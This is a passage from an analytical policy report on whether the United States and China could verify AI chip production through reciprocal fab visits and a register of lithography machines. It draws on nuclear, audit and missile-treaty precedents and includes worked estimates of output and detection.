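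### Inspecting Chinese auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China kept the board's inspectors away from auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would end American trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The law put well over a hundred Chinese companies at risk of a trading ban.

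The board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022. It allowed the board to see complete audit papers, interview staff, and choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side. Inspectors could read some sensitive information, such as personal data, but not take it away. More than thirty inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. They found serious deficiencies in seven, which suggests that the Chinese side had not shown them only the best work.

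The agreement succeeded because refusal would have had serious consequences on a fixed date, and because the subject was narrow. Inspectors wanted to check whether an auditor had done its job, which they could do without entering the factories of the companies it audited. China could also protect its secrets by having companies leave American exchanges. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but their departure put some of the most sensitive audits beyond the board's reach in future.

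Such an exit would be harder to include in a fab agreement. A count of advanced chips would be nearly useless if the most sensitive plants could withdraw, whereas an audit of listed companies would still inform investors about the remaining plants.

### The nuclear laboratories

The closest parallel to the Argentine and Brazilian visits involved nuclear weapons scientists. In the mid-1990s the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began an exchange programme with Chinese counterparts, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The scientists visited each other and held workshops on how to verify a nuclear test ban, control exports and protect nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

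The programme worked while both governments were interested in the test ban, which they signed in 1996, and while the scientists could talk about measurement without discussing weapon designs. Unlike the checks on importers and auditors, it was reciprocal, but neither side would lose money or technology by leaving.

The exchanges ended amid accusations of spying. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon designs, and Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of helping. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. After nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security through civilian agencies, and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

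Suspicion that the exchanges had leaked a design was enough to make contact with Chinese weapons scientists politically impossible. Visits to chip plants would be at least as vulnerable to suspicion, because the two governments already accuse each other of stealing technology. Goodwill also seems to be a poor basis for access between these two countries. China eventually allowed the checks on importers and auditors, after long interruptions or refusals, because it stood to lose something valuable otherwise. The laboratory exchanges had no such protection.

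### The South American conditions, one by one

Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over the dams before they signed a nuclear agreement. The United States and China have not settled theirs over Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on the island to avoid upheaval in the relationship. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed both Taiwan and competition in technology as unresolved after the September meeting. These two problems overlap because Taiwanese plants make most of the world's advanced AI chips, whereas the dispute over the dams was unrelated to uranium.

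The United States and China both have large AI industries that they intend to keep, whereas the South American enrichment plants were still small. An agreement could therefore at most count or limit chips. If chips were counted, a Chinese company with chips obtained in breach of American controls would want to leave them out of any declaration, much as North Korea left out plutonium.

**The right parties.** This condition is partly met. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries would not leave out a key party, as any deal between India and Pakistan would leave out China. But many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, and the most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands. Visits only to fabs in the United States and China would miss most of the supply that American AI companies depend on.

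**Plant operators who accept the result.** China's request for looser chip controls suggests that it might accept some openness in return for technology, as the Brazilian navy did. But the US government would then have to give up some of the lead that Bessent wants to protect. If he is right about why there have been few H200 orders, the small number also suggests that China is now less willing to make concessions for access to American chips.

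Argentina and Brazil had specialists on the Permanent Committee to design the checks first. Asia Society finds that in the United States, a Commerce Department centre has the most expertise in testing advanced models but no power over their release. The White House forced out the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. Both governments would need people who understand chip plants too, and neither has publicly assigned anyone to work out checks with the other side. They have at least avoided the Korean mistake of promising inspections before designing them.

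The relationship looks best on confidence in other fields. The two governments are cutting some tariffs, cooperating against the fentanyl trade and working on military crisis communication, and their leaders may meet four times in one year. However, Argentina and Brazil were building a common market, while Bessent describes the American aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple". The trade truce expires in January unless Trump and Xi renew it, a decision they have left for Miami.

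## What reciprocal fab visits would involve

The idea of reciprocal fab visits is extrapolated from the presidential visits to Pilcaniyeu and Aramar. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed them, and researchers who plan how to check AI agreements tend to go straight to declarations and inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. It also sketches a path to the treaty in stages, none of which has officials simply tour each other's fabs. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and limited public data on hardware. They would then confidentially tell each other where their large data centres are, and later negotiate the monitoring of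 chip production.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that when international inspectors check a chemical plant, they begin with a tour and then examine the site and its records. A treaty gives those inspectors the right to be there. The United States and China have no such treaty on chips, so a tour may be the most that either would allow.

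### Choosing the two fabs

A plausible Chinese candidate is Huali Microelectronics' fab in Shanghai. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited news that Huali was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips there, the generation that SMIC already makes for Huawei. The state-owned Hua Hong group owns Huali, so Beijing could volunteer the fab without persuading private shareholders. At the time of the report, the fab was not on the US export blacklist, so American officials could have visited without seeming to reward a company they had punished. The 7-nanometre line is also new and, like Pilcaniyeu in 1987, probably produces little so far.

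The natural American counterpart would be the plant near Phoenix where TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produces AI chips for Nvidia. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a Chinese official touring a Taiwanese company's fab as a guest of the US government would be awkward for all three. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept chip inspectors under their treaty in a similar way. Such an arrangement would take a lot of negotiation for just a tour.

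Intel's Fab 52, in nearby Chandler, would be simpler because an American company owns it. It started production in 2025 using EUV machines. But Intel mainly makes processors for ordinary computers and servers there, so Chinese guests would see some very advanced technology but learn little about the supply of American AI chips.

### The delegation and the route

Each government could send eight people: two officials, four engineers and two interpreters who know the vocabulary of chipmaking. The engineers would matter most, since Alfonsín and Sarney had trouble following what the technicians told them. One engineer should know lithography, another should know factory scheduling, and a third should know power and water supply. The fourth should have worked as a nuclear or arms control inspector.

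Both hosts would surely refuse anyone from a rival chipmaker, an intelligence agency or an office that enforces export controls. That would leave mostly academics, retired engineers and staff of government laboratories, few of whom have worked in an advanced fab recently.

The guests would see most of the plant through glass. Workers make chips in a cleanroom because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes on overhead rails. A one-day route could have four stops.

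| Stop | Shown | Covered or withheld | What guests could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing room | Claimed capacity, broad types of chip | Customers, prices, share of chips that work | What the host is willing to claim |
| Corridor beside the cleanroom | Lithography machines from outside | Screens, labels, the patterns for each chip | Number of machines, and whether any use EUV |
| Power and water plant | Substation, pumps, tanks | Meter records | Whether the site could support a much larger fab |
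| Loading dock | Sealed boxes of wafers | Addresses, chip designs | Whether anything is leaving the plant |

The power and water plant would be one of the more useful stops. A host could keep visitors out of a second cleanroom, but would find it harder to explain a substation twice the size the first cleanroom needs. The Brazilian diplomat who studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu reasoned in a similar way.

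The two delegations would benefit differently. In Shanghai, the Americans could see roughly how large the new line was and whether it was running, which would help them judge how well their export controls were working. In Arizona, the Chinese would see how a leading fab arranges its machines and how much floor space it has left for more. That would be useful to an industry trying to catch up, whereas Intel would learn much less of commercial value from Huali. A one-for-one exchange would look fair, but each government would probably hear complaints at home that it had given away more than it got.

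### How much twenty machines can make

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put a limit on its output. Guests on a tour could try the same. Suppose that the Americans in Shanghai count twenty immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the pattern by putting water between the lens and the wafer. A machine prints one layer of the pattern at a time, so each wafer has to come back many times:

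**wafers per month = machines × exposures per hour × share of time in use × hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer**

According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024 can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. A fab without EUV machines has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each.

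The guests would still have to guess whether the fab sends every layer through the twenty immersion machines, or only the critical layers and prints the rest on older, cheaper machines. If the twenty machines run at the slower speed for an assumed 70 per cent of the 730 hours in a month, they make about 2.8 million exposures.

| Layers printed on the twenty machines | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per month |
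|---|---|---|
| 12 critical layers, twice each | 24 | 117,000 |
| 12 critical layers, four times each | 48 | 59,000 |
| All 80 layers, critical ones twice | 92 | 31,000 |
| All 80 layers, critical ones four times | 116 | 24,000 |

The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest, even though the guests counted the machines correctly. Allowing for the range of speeds, and for machines that run between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, widens the range to 17,000 to 181,000 wafers. The guests could not narrow this range much by watching the machines, because one that is busy during their tour may be idle for the rest of the week.

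The number of wafers also doesn't determine the number of AI chips, because the same machines print phone chips and many chips come out faulty. In the case of 31,000 wafers a month, suppose each wafer has room for 80 large AI chips. If a tenth of the wafers carry AI chips and 20 per cent of those chips work, the fab makes about 50,000 working AI chips a month. If half the wafers carry them and 60 per cent work, it makes about 740,000.

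Over a year, that is either 600,000 chips or almost 9 million. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million of the main processor chips in its AI products. Even after an honest tour, the Americans could not tell whether this fab would make about a third of the target or more than five times the target.

They would also have seen only a small part of the Chinese industry, which has several hundred immersion machines. Some of Huawei's chips did not come from Chinese fabs. According to the House committee, TSMC made nearly three million for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies were not yet mass-producing when the committee reported. If the supply of memory limits how many processors Huawei can make, the Americans could not work out that number by counting immersion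 machines.

### What would settle the output

Lithography machines record their exposures. An inspector who could read those records at the start and end of a month would no longer have to guess the machines' speed or the hours they ran. The number of exposures per wafer would still be uncertain, so counting the wafers as they left would be better.

Scher and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep monitors at the gates of a missile plant in the other country for thirteen years. The monitors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them. The Americans were at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, in Utah.

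A box of wafers is much easier to slip past a gate than a missile. At 25 wafers to a box, a fab that makes 31,000 a month ships about 41 boxes a day, which would fit in one lorry. Monitors could easily count the boxes, but they would have to watch every exit.

Inspectors would then have to work out which wafers held AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. But manufacturers attach the memory later, usually at another plant, so an inspector at the fab would have to examine the circuits, which are among the customer's most closely guarded secrets.

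### Private owners

A state commission ran Pilcaniyeu and the Brazilian navy ran Aramar, so a president could open either plant if he could get his own officials to cooperate. Trump could not open Fab 52 in the same way, because Intel could refuse. It would worry about its secrets, its customers' contracts and the cost of disrupting production.

American industry has resisted similar inspections before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared inspections would expose its trade secrets.

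Still, even real inspections are possible at privately owned plants. Hercules, a private company, owned the plant at Magna, which operated for years with Soviet monitors at its gates. American chemical companies admit international inspectors under the treaty banning chemical weapons, which Congress put into domestic law in 1998.

For a single tour, the US government would only need to persuade one company. It bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025, and although it agreed to be a passive shareholder, Intel has good reason to keep it happy. The industry also has its own contacts in China. In December 2025 the head of China's trade promotion council met the president of the US Semiconductor Industry Association in the United States (Zhong, 2025, *China, US bolster semi-conductor cooperation in high-level talks*). An invitation through these contacts might attract less attention than one from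 the White House.

Persuasion has its limits, because a company that agrees only as a favour to the president will probably offer a very dull tour.

### When looking counts as exporting

American export rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The rules cover conversation and visual inspection as well as documents. An Intel engineer in Arizona could therefore break the law by answering a Chinese guest's question too fully.

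The rules apply only if the guest learns something controlled, though. Seeing a closed machine from a corridor probably would not count, because the casing of an EUV machine shows very little about how its more than 100,000 parts work. For anything more revealing, Intel could apply for a licence, as American chip companies already do when they employ Chinese engineers. The Commerce Department could approve one quickly if the president wanted the visit. The harder part would be political, because an official would have to sign a licence letting Chinese visitors see technology that the department tries to keep from China.

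The Americans in Shanghai would need legal advice too. Since 2022 US rules have restricted the help that American citizens may give to advanced chipmaking in China, so a retired engineer who suggested a fix for a faulty process could get into trouble at home. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security, so Huali's staff would want to know exactly what they were allowed to say. The two governments could settle both problems in advance with a short written list of permitted subjects, but the engineers would then find it harder to have the unplanned conversations that make a visit worthwhile.

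### Trade secrets and spies

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A government has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping its word, but fears that whatever it reveals will make it less secure.

Fabs are better prepared for visits than most secret sites because outsiders regularly work in them. The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site in China. Chinese fabs have evidently learned to let a foreign engineer repair one machine without revealing what the rest of the line is doing. The valuable settings for each process step are stored in software, so visitors could not see them by looking through a window.

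A good engineer would still learn something. He might notice an unusual number of measuring instruments, which could suggest that the fab was struggling with faults, or recognise a supplier's machine by its shape. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors can see, as at Resende. That could work when inspectors have a narrow question, such as how many wafers left this month. A tour isn't meant to answer a particular question, so the hosts cannot easily decide what is safe to leave uncovered and will tend to cover everything.

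The two governments might find it easier to agree on a visit to answer a specific question than on a general tour of a chip plant. Even so, neither could rule out spying accusations like those that ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges.

### Machines the host should not have

Beijing's greatest worry would probably be that American visitors would recognise equipment the fab had obtained or improved despite export controls. The House committee cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. The upgrades let them keep making 7-nanometre chips without buying new restricted machines. The committee also notes that nobody had publicly identified the suppliers for Huali's new line.

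Not all of this is illegal, but American officials who learned how Huali had equipped its line could blacklist the company, press the suppliers or ask the Dutch government to stop the maintenance. The existing checks on Chinese importers are a poor way to find out, since they can take weeks or months to arrange, according to a bipartisan letter that the committee quotes. A friendly tour of Huali could show officials in an afternoon what such checks had missed for years.

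Argentina faced no such risk at Pilcaniyeu, because Brazil had not supplied the plant and had no export controls to enforce against it. A Brazilian engineer who recognised an imported pump could not have stopped Argentina from getting another. Brazil's situation at Resende in 2004 was closer to China's, because Brazil was suspected of hiding copied European parts, but the inspectors there worked for the IAEA and had no equipment sales to cut off.

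The two governments could try to reduce the danger by agreeing that the United States would not use anything its delegation saw to enforce export controls, and that the delegation would include no Commerce Department officials. This would help a little, but the visitors could not forget what they had seen, and a president's promise would not bind Congress. Supporters of the MATCH Act, which members of Congress were promoting in May 2026, would be very interested in a list of the machines at Huali. The act would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones (The Next Web, 2026).

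China could avoid the problem by covering the machines or showing a different fab. If the machines were covered, the Americans could not make even the crude estimate above. A fab with only Chinese-made or plainly legal equipment would be safe to show, but it would probably not be the one Washington was worried about.

### How feasible researchers think inspections are

Researchers are fairly optimistic about inspecting fabs, mainly because they ask whether inspectors could do the job once governments had agreed to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs their highest feasibility rating and thought governments could set it up in under a year. Inspectors would use cameras, stock checks and employee interviews to confirm that a fab had its declared capacity, built in any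 agreed control features, and was not making or shipping unauthorised chips.

The rating depends on governments everywhere being as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and relations in December 2026 are far from that point. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

Later studies reach similar technical conclusions. Scher and colleagues judge that monitoring existing chip production is "quite feasible" because so few companies make the essential parts. Their treaty would halt AI chip production where monitoring proved impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to enforce a limit on the number of chips or to ensure that a fab produces only authorised designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection,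 including at fabs, as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Cheaper methods exist, but a host can abuse them more easily. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers video tours directed by an auditor as a way to check where exported chips are. She warns that the people being checked could stage the tour or fake the pictures with AI. A video tour of a fab would have the same weakness, and the guests could not look behind a door.

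Fab inspections may be feasible, but they are not central to most plans for AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds fab inspections in only three, although six would track chip production in some way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, none of which is a fab inspection. Three rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The checks are meant to show how people use chips, which cannot be learned by counting them at the factory.

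Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. This favours fab visits. The possibility of a hidden second plant badly weakened the tours of Pilcaniyeu and Aramar, but it seems to be a smaller worry for the most advanced chips.

Concealment is a more serious problem below the frontier. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips for use in making 7-nanometre ones. A government could therefore hide production inside a known, ordinary fab. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capability as the way to cheat a fab inspection. A guest who stays in the corridor would be easier to fool than an inspector.

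Koopmanschap and Barten also say that they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems are the main obstacles to a first visit between the United States and China.

### How plausible a visit is

A visit would be cheap, and either side could call it off without breaking a treaty. China may even want to show off its chip technology. Two days before Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, state television broadcast pictures of Huawei's secret chip laboratory in prime time. The Brazilian navy was similarly willing to let Argentines see centrifuges that it was proud of. The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other, yet they accepted much closer scrutiny of their factories, with monitors at the missile plants in Votkinsk and Magna. The Soviet Union had objected to on-site inspections for decades before that.

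A visit could also begin to build a group of specialists from both sides who had met and used the same terms. They would at least find out whether each side used "capacity" to mean wafers started or wafers finished, a difference that could wreck a later agreement on numbers.

However, the tour would probably tell each government little that it could not learn in other ways. Satellite images show a fab and its substation, and ASML knows how many machines it has sold to China. Washington does not know how Chinese fabs have upgraded their machines, who helps them or how many good chips they make. Beijing has strong reasons to hide all of this as long as the United States is trying to hold back China's chip industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers an international AI agency of American allies, without China, more likely than one that includes it, partly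 because of espionage fears and Chinese anger at the export controls.

A showcase visit therefore seems plausible if Trump and Xi want one. China could show a fab with Chinese-made equipment, and the United States could show the corridor at Fab 52. A visit to Huali's new line with the lithography machines uncovered is much less likely under the present controls. China would risk the supply of machines and spare parts to that line, so it would want something valuable in return, most obviously licences for the equipment that the United States is trying to withhold.

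## A sequence of steps for chip plants, and how long it would take

The visits between Argentina and Brazil were part of a longer series of steps that began with a declaration and ended with inspectors. Neither the United States nor China has proposed such a series for chip plants. The table adapts the South American steps to chip plants and gives, for each, a test for moving to the next step and a sign of trouble.

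| Step | What the two governments would do | Reason to move on | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Promise to work towards telling each other how many advanced AI chips they make | Both publish the same definition of such a chip | Each capital publishes its own wording |
| Technical committee | Send engineers and officials to meet every 120 days | It agrees on a draft method of counting | Two missed meetings in a row |
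| Advance notice | Report new fabs and new generations of chips or machines before announcing them | Notices contain real news | Each side still learns the news from the press |
| Visits | Show each other one fab, then a second | Hosts answer engineers' follow-up questions | The host offers only the same showcase plant |
| Machine register | List all advanced lithography machines and allow spot checks | A year of checks with every mismatch explained | Refused checks or unexplained gaps |
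| Binding agreement | Give inspectors a legal right of entry | Inspections continue through a political quarrel | A "temporary" pause with no end date |

The 1985 declaration did not define "peaceful", so both countries could keep claiming a right to nuclear explosions for another five years. American and Chinese officials already use different names for the subject of their AI dialogue. A shared definition of an advanced AI chip, based on its speed and memory, would be a modest achievement, but the committee would need one to know what to count. Scher and colleagues would also have the two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, which would be worthwhile but would not help the committee count chips.

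The committee could be modelled on IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes a coordinating group with technical subgroups that include company representatives. One more subgroup could handle chip-making. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It met several times a year in private, and either side could call a special session. Under the later New START treaty, the equivalent commission did not meet after October 2021. The missed meetings were an early warning, more than a year before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

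Advance notice would be the easiest step. In July 2026 the public learned from two anonymous sources that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day. Beijing could have told Washington the day before, as Argentina and Brazil did with their enrichment news. Scher and colleagues suggest giving notice of large AI training runs before they start, which would be more useful because a government can still ask questions about a plan but can do little in response to a finished achievement.

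### A register of lithography machines

The register would do for chip plants roughly what the common accounting system did for uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts EUV machines in the top tier of a proposed control list and would track components with barcodes or radio tags, backed by audits and site inspections. A register for the United States and China would also need to cover immersion DUV machines, since Chinese fabs make their best chips with them. It could work as follows:

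1. Each government orders its fabs to report every such machine, with its maker, model, serial number, exact position and any upgrades.
2. The governments exchange lists and compare them with the makers' delivery records.
3. Inspectors check the serial numbers at each fab and put a numbered seal across the fixings that hold each machine to its base, so that nobody can move it without breaking the seal.
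4. A fab that wants to move, sell, upgrade or scrap a machine gives 30 days' notice. Inspectors remove the seal, and the receiving fab reports the machine's arrival.
5. Every few months, inspectors pick machines from the list at random and ask to see them within two days. They also pick a few areas of cleanroom at random and look for machines that are not on the list.
6. The committee has a fixed time to explain any mismatch.

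Suppose China lists 400 machines, but eight of them are somewhere else. Inspectors who check 40 at random have about a 57 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If they draw a new sample of 40 every quarter and the same eight stay missing, the chance rises to about 97 per cent within a year.

The two governments would have to settle the last step in advance. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centres, argues that checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a cheat can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every fault as a violation. The draft calls for a procedure in which the host discloses more and more until both sides can tell error from malice. For a missing machine, the inspectors might ask for the fab's paperwork, then the maker's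 service records, and finally a visit to wherever the machine is supposed to have gone.

China would object to a full list, as it would to a tour, because the list could help Washington enforce export controls. The same draft uses a cryptographic technique that could ease this concern. Each government would combine every entry on its list with a secret random number, turn the result into a short code, and hand over only the codes. Nobody could work out an entry from its code, but if a government later changed the entry, it would no longer match the code. Inspectors would choose codes at random and see only the matching entries. The United States could not then compare the whole list with ASML's records, although it could still ask about particular serial numbers.

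Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is doubtful about inventories of this sort. She assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates an itemised list of data-centre hardware low for feasibility, because a central body would need the power to demand it. This objection is weaker for two governments that can each give orders to their own companies, as Argentina and Brazil did. She rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping data as highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission. Researchers could use those sources to start an unofficial list of lithography machines before the governments agree on anything.

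### Counting machines and measuring uranium

Machines are easier to account for than uranium, which has to be measured, so a uranium plant's accounts never balance exactly. If a fab starts the year with 20 machines, receives three and ships one, it should have 22, and a count of 21 cannot be a measurement error. Nor can a thief remove a machine weighing many tonnes a little at a time, as he could with uranium.

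A single machine can print enough chips to matter. In the earlier example of a tour in Shanghai, twenty machines could print about 31,000 wafers a month, or roughly 1,500 each. If all of one machine's wafers carried large AI chips and only 20 per cent of the chips worked, that machine could print nearly 300,000 working chips a year, almost a fifth of Huawei's target for 2026. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden machine would need a whole fab around it, but inspectors who were right about 399 machines out of 400 could still have missed something important.

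Uranium is also better evidence of what its owner has been doing than a lithography machine is. Inspectors can measure its enrichment, and a swab may pick up particles from months before. A lithography machine can switch from printing phone chips to printing AI chips and look no different afterward. Engineers can also make it more capable by fitting better parts, without changing its serial number. The register would be like a count of centrifuges, whereas at Resende the IAEA left the centrifuges covered and measured the uranium.

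Seals are also less useful in a fab. A cylinder of uranium can sit sealed in a storeroom for years, but chip-making machines run day and night, and engineers have to open them for maintenance. Inspectors could seal a machine to its base but not seal it shut. The draft on data centres assumes that seals alone would not stop a capable government, and relies on random inspections and either cameras or guards.

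Chinese-made machines are the largest gap, because they do not appear in any foreign company's records. SMIC has reportedly been running one since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but nobody has publicly shown the machine now in production or said how fast it works. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The customers are SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and Hua Hong, whose parent group also owns the Huali fab. By the end of 2027, these machines could outnumber the twenty in the Shanghai example. Inspectors would therefore need access to the factory that builds them, which China would probably guard even more closely than a fab.

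### The South American timetable, starting now

The first presidential visit to a plant came about 20 months after Argentina and Brazil's declaration, and the treaty came five years and eight months after the declaration. The last column applies the same intervals to a declaration at the Miami summit in December 2026, though nobody has announced plans for one.

| Step | Argentina and Brazil | Months after declaration | United States and China at the same pace |
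|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | November 1985 | 0 | December 2026 |
| First presidential visit to a plant | July 1987 | 20 | August 2028 |
| Standing committee | April 1988 | 28 | April 2029 |
| Common accounting system | November 1990 | 60 | December 2031 |
| Treaty creating inspectors | July 1991 | 68 | August 2032 |
| Agreement with the IAEA in force | March 1994 | 99 | March 2035 |

This timetable leaves out the preparation. Argentina and Brazil had signed their first nuclear agreement five and a half years before the declaration.

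Uranium enrichment changed little while Argentina and Brazil negotiated, but AI will change more during talks over chip plants. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in December 2026 would take about 16,000 in August 2028 and about 200 in August 2032. At the low yield in the example above, 200 working chips would come from about 13 wafers, or half a box.

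Hidden data centres would also become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres with more than about 10,000 leading chips but may miss smaller ones. At the slowest rate of progress, the model that now needs 100,000 chips would fit in one of those smaller data centres by early 2029, between the first fab tour and the first meeting of the standing committee. At the fastest rate, it would fit by the middle of 2027. Counting chips would remain useful for the most advanced models of 2029, because they will probably still need enormous numbers of chips, but it would be much less useful for preventing anyone from obtaining today's capabilities.

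Meanwhile, the number of chips not counted in any register keeps growing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

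In June 2026 the AI Futures Project expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, but production was reported a month later (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). The forecast may still prove right about scale. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes only a move towards limited commercial use. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130 and notes that a Chinese EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. But Chinese toolmakers are becoming less dependent on imports. The toolmaker SMEE says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its systems for printing wafers are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

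ASML's records still cover most of the advanced machines in China. That share will shrink every year, so a register would be easier to check if it began in 2027 than in 2031.

### Which steps could go faster

Most of the delay in Argentina and Brazil was political. Once both governments wanted an accounting system, their officials needed only a few meetings in 1990 to draft the rules.

The United States and China could issue a declaration, appoint the committee on the same day, and start giving advance notice immediately. If the committee then worked as fast as the South American drafters, it could draft a register by the end of 2027 and try it at one fab in each country by the middle of 2028. The two governments could run the trial on a political promise instead of a treaty, as Argentina and Brazil did with their accounting system in its first year. A binding agreement would take longer,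 since the US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

The United States and China could probably skip the showcase visits. Such visits did little to persuade Brazil to accept inspectors, and visitors would learn little about a fab's output from a tour. The first visitors could instead check ten serial numbers. Their hosts would know what they had come to see and could cover everything else. Engineers would lose the chance to look around and talk informally, but they could get to know each other on the committee.

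Whether rivals can skip the trust-building depends partly on whether they need trust. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks on the pace of AI development require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Under START, the two superpowers inspected each other's missiles while preparing to fight each other, which supports this view. But Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, expects mutual transparency about sensitive strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. Both can be right, because self-interest is enough only when each government wants the other's information more than it fears giving up its own. Under the present export controls, China has more to fear from a register than the United States does, and a faster timetable would not change that.

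The committee's work is the one thing that should not be skipped, as the failure of the two Koreas' inspection plan showed.

### Starting somewhere other than a fab

The two governments have already chosen to start elsewhere, by comparing how they test AI models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that this has become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said that the results resembled his company's. Singer proposes that the two sides discuss how to organise attempts to make a model misbehave, without sharing specialist knowledge of biology that could make a model more dangerous, or the prompts that extract sensitive data.

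Brookings wants an exchange without bargaining, in which each side adopts whatever precautions it thinks sensible for its own reasons, as Biden and Xi did when they affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. Because neither side owes the other anything, such talks are hard to wreck, but they also give neither side a right to check on the other. Singer and Brookings both reject any deal in which the United States loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Without such a deal, China has little reason to open a sensitive fab, so if Washington takes their advice, model testing may go ahead while the fabs stay closed.

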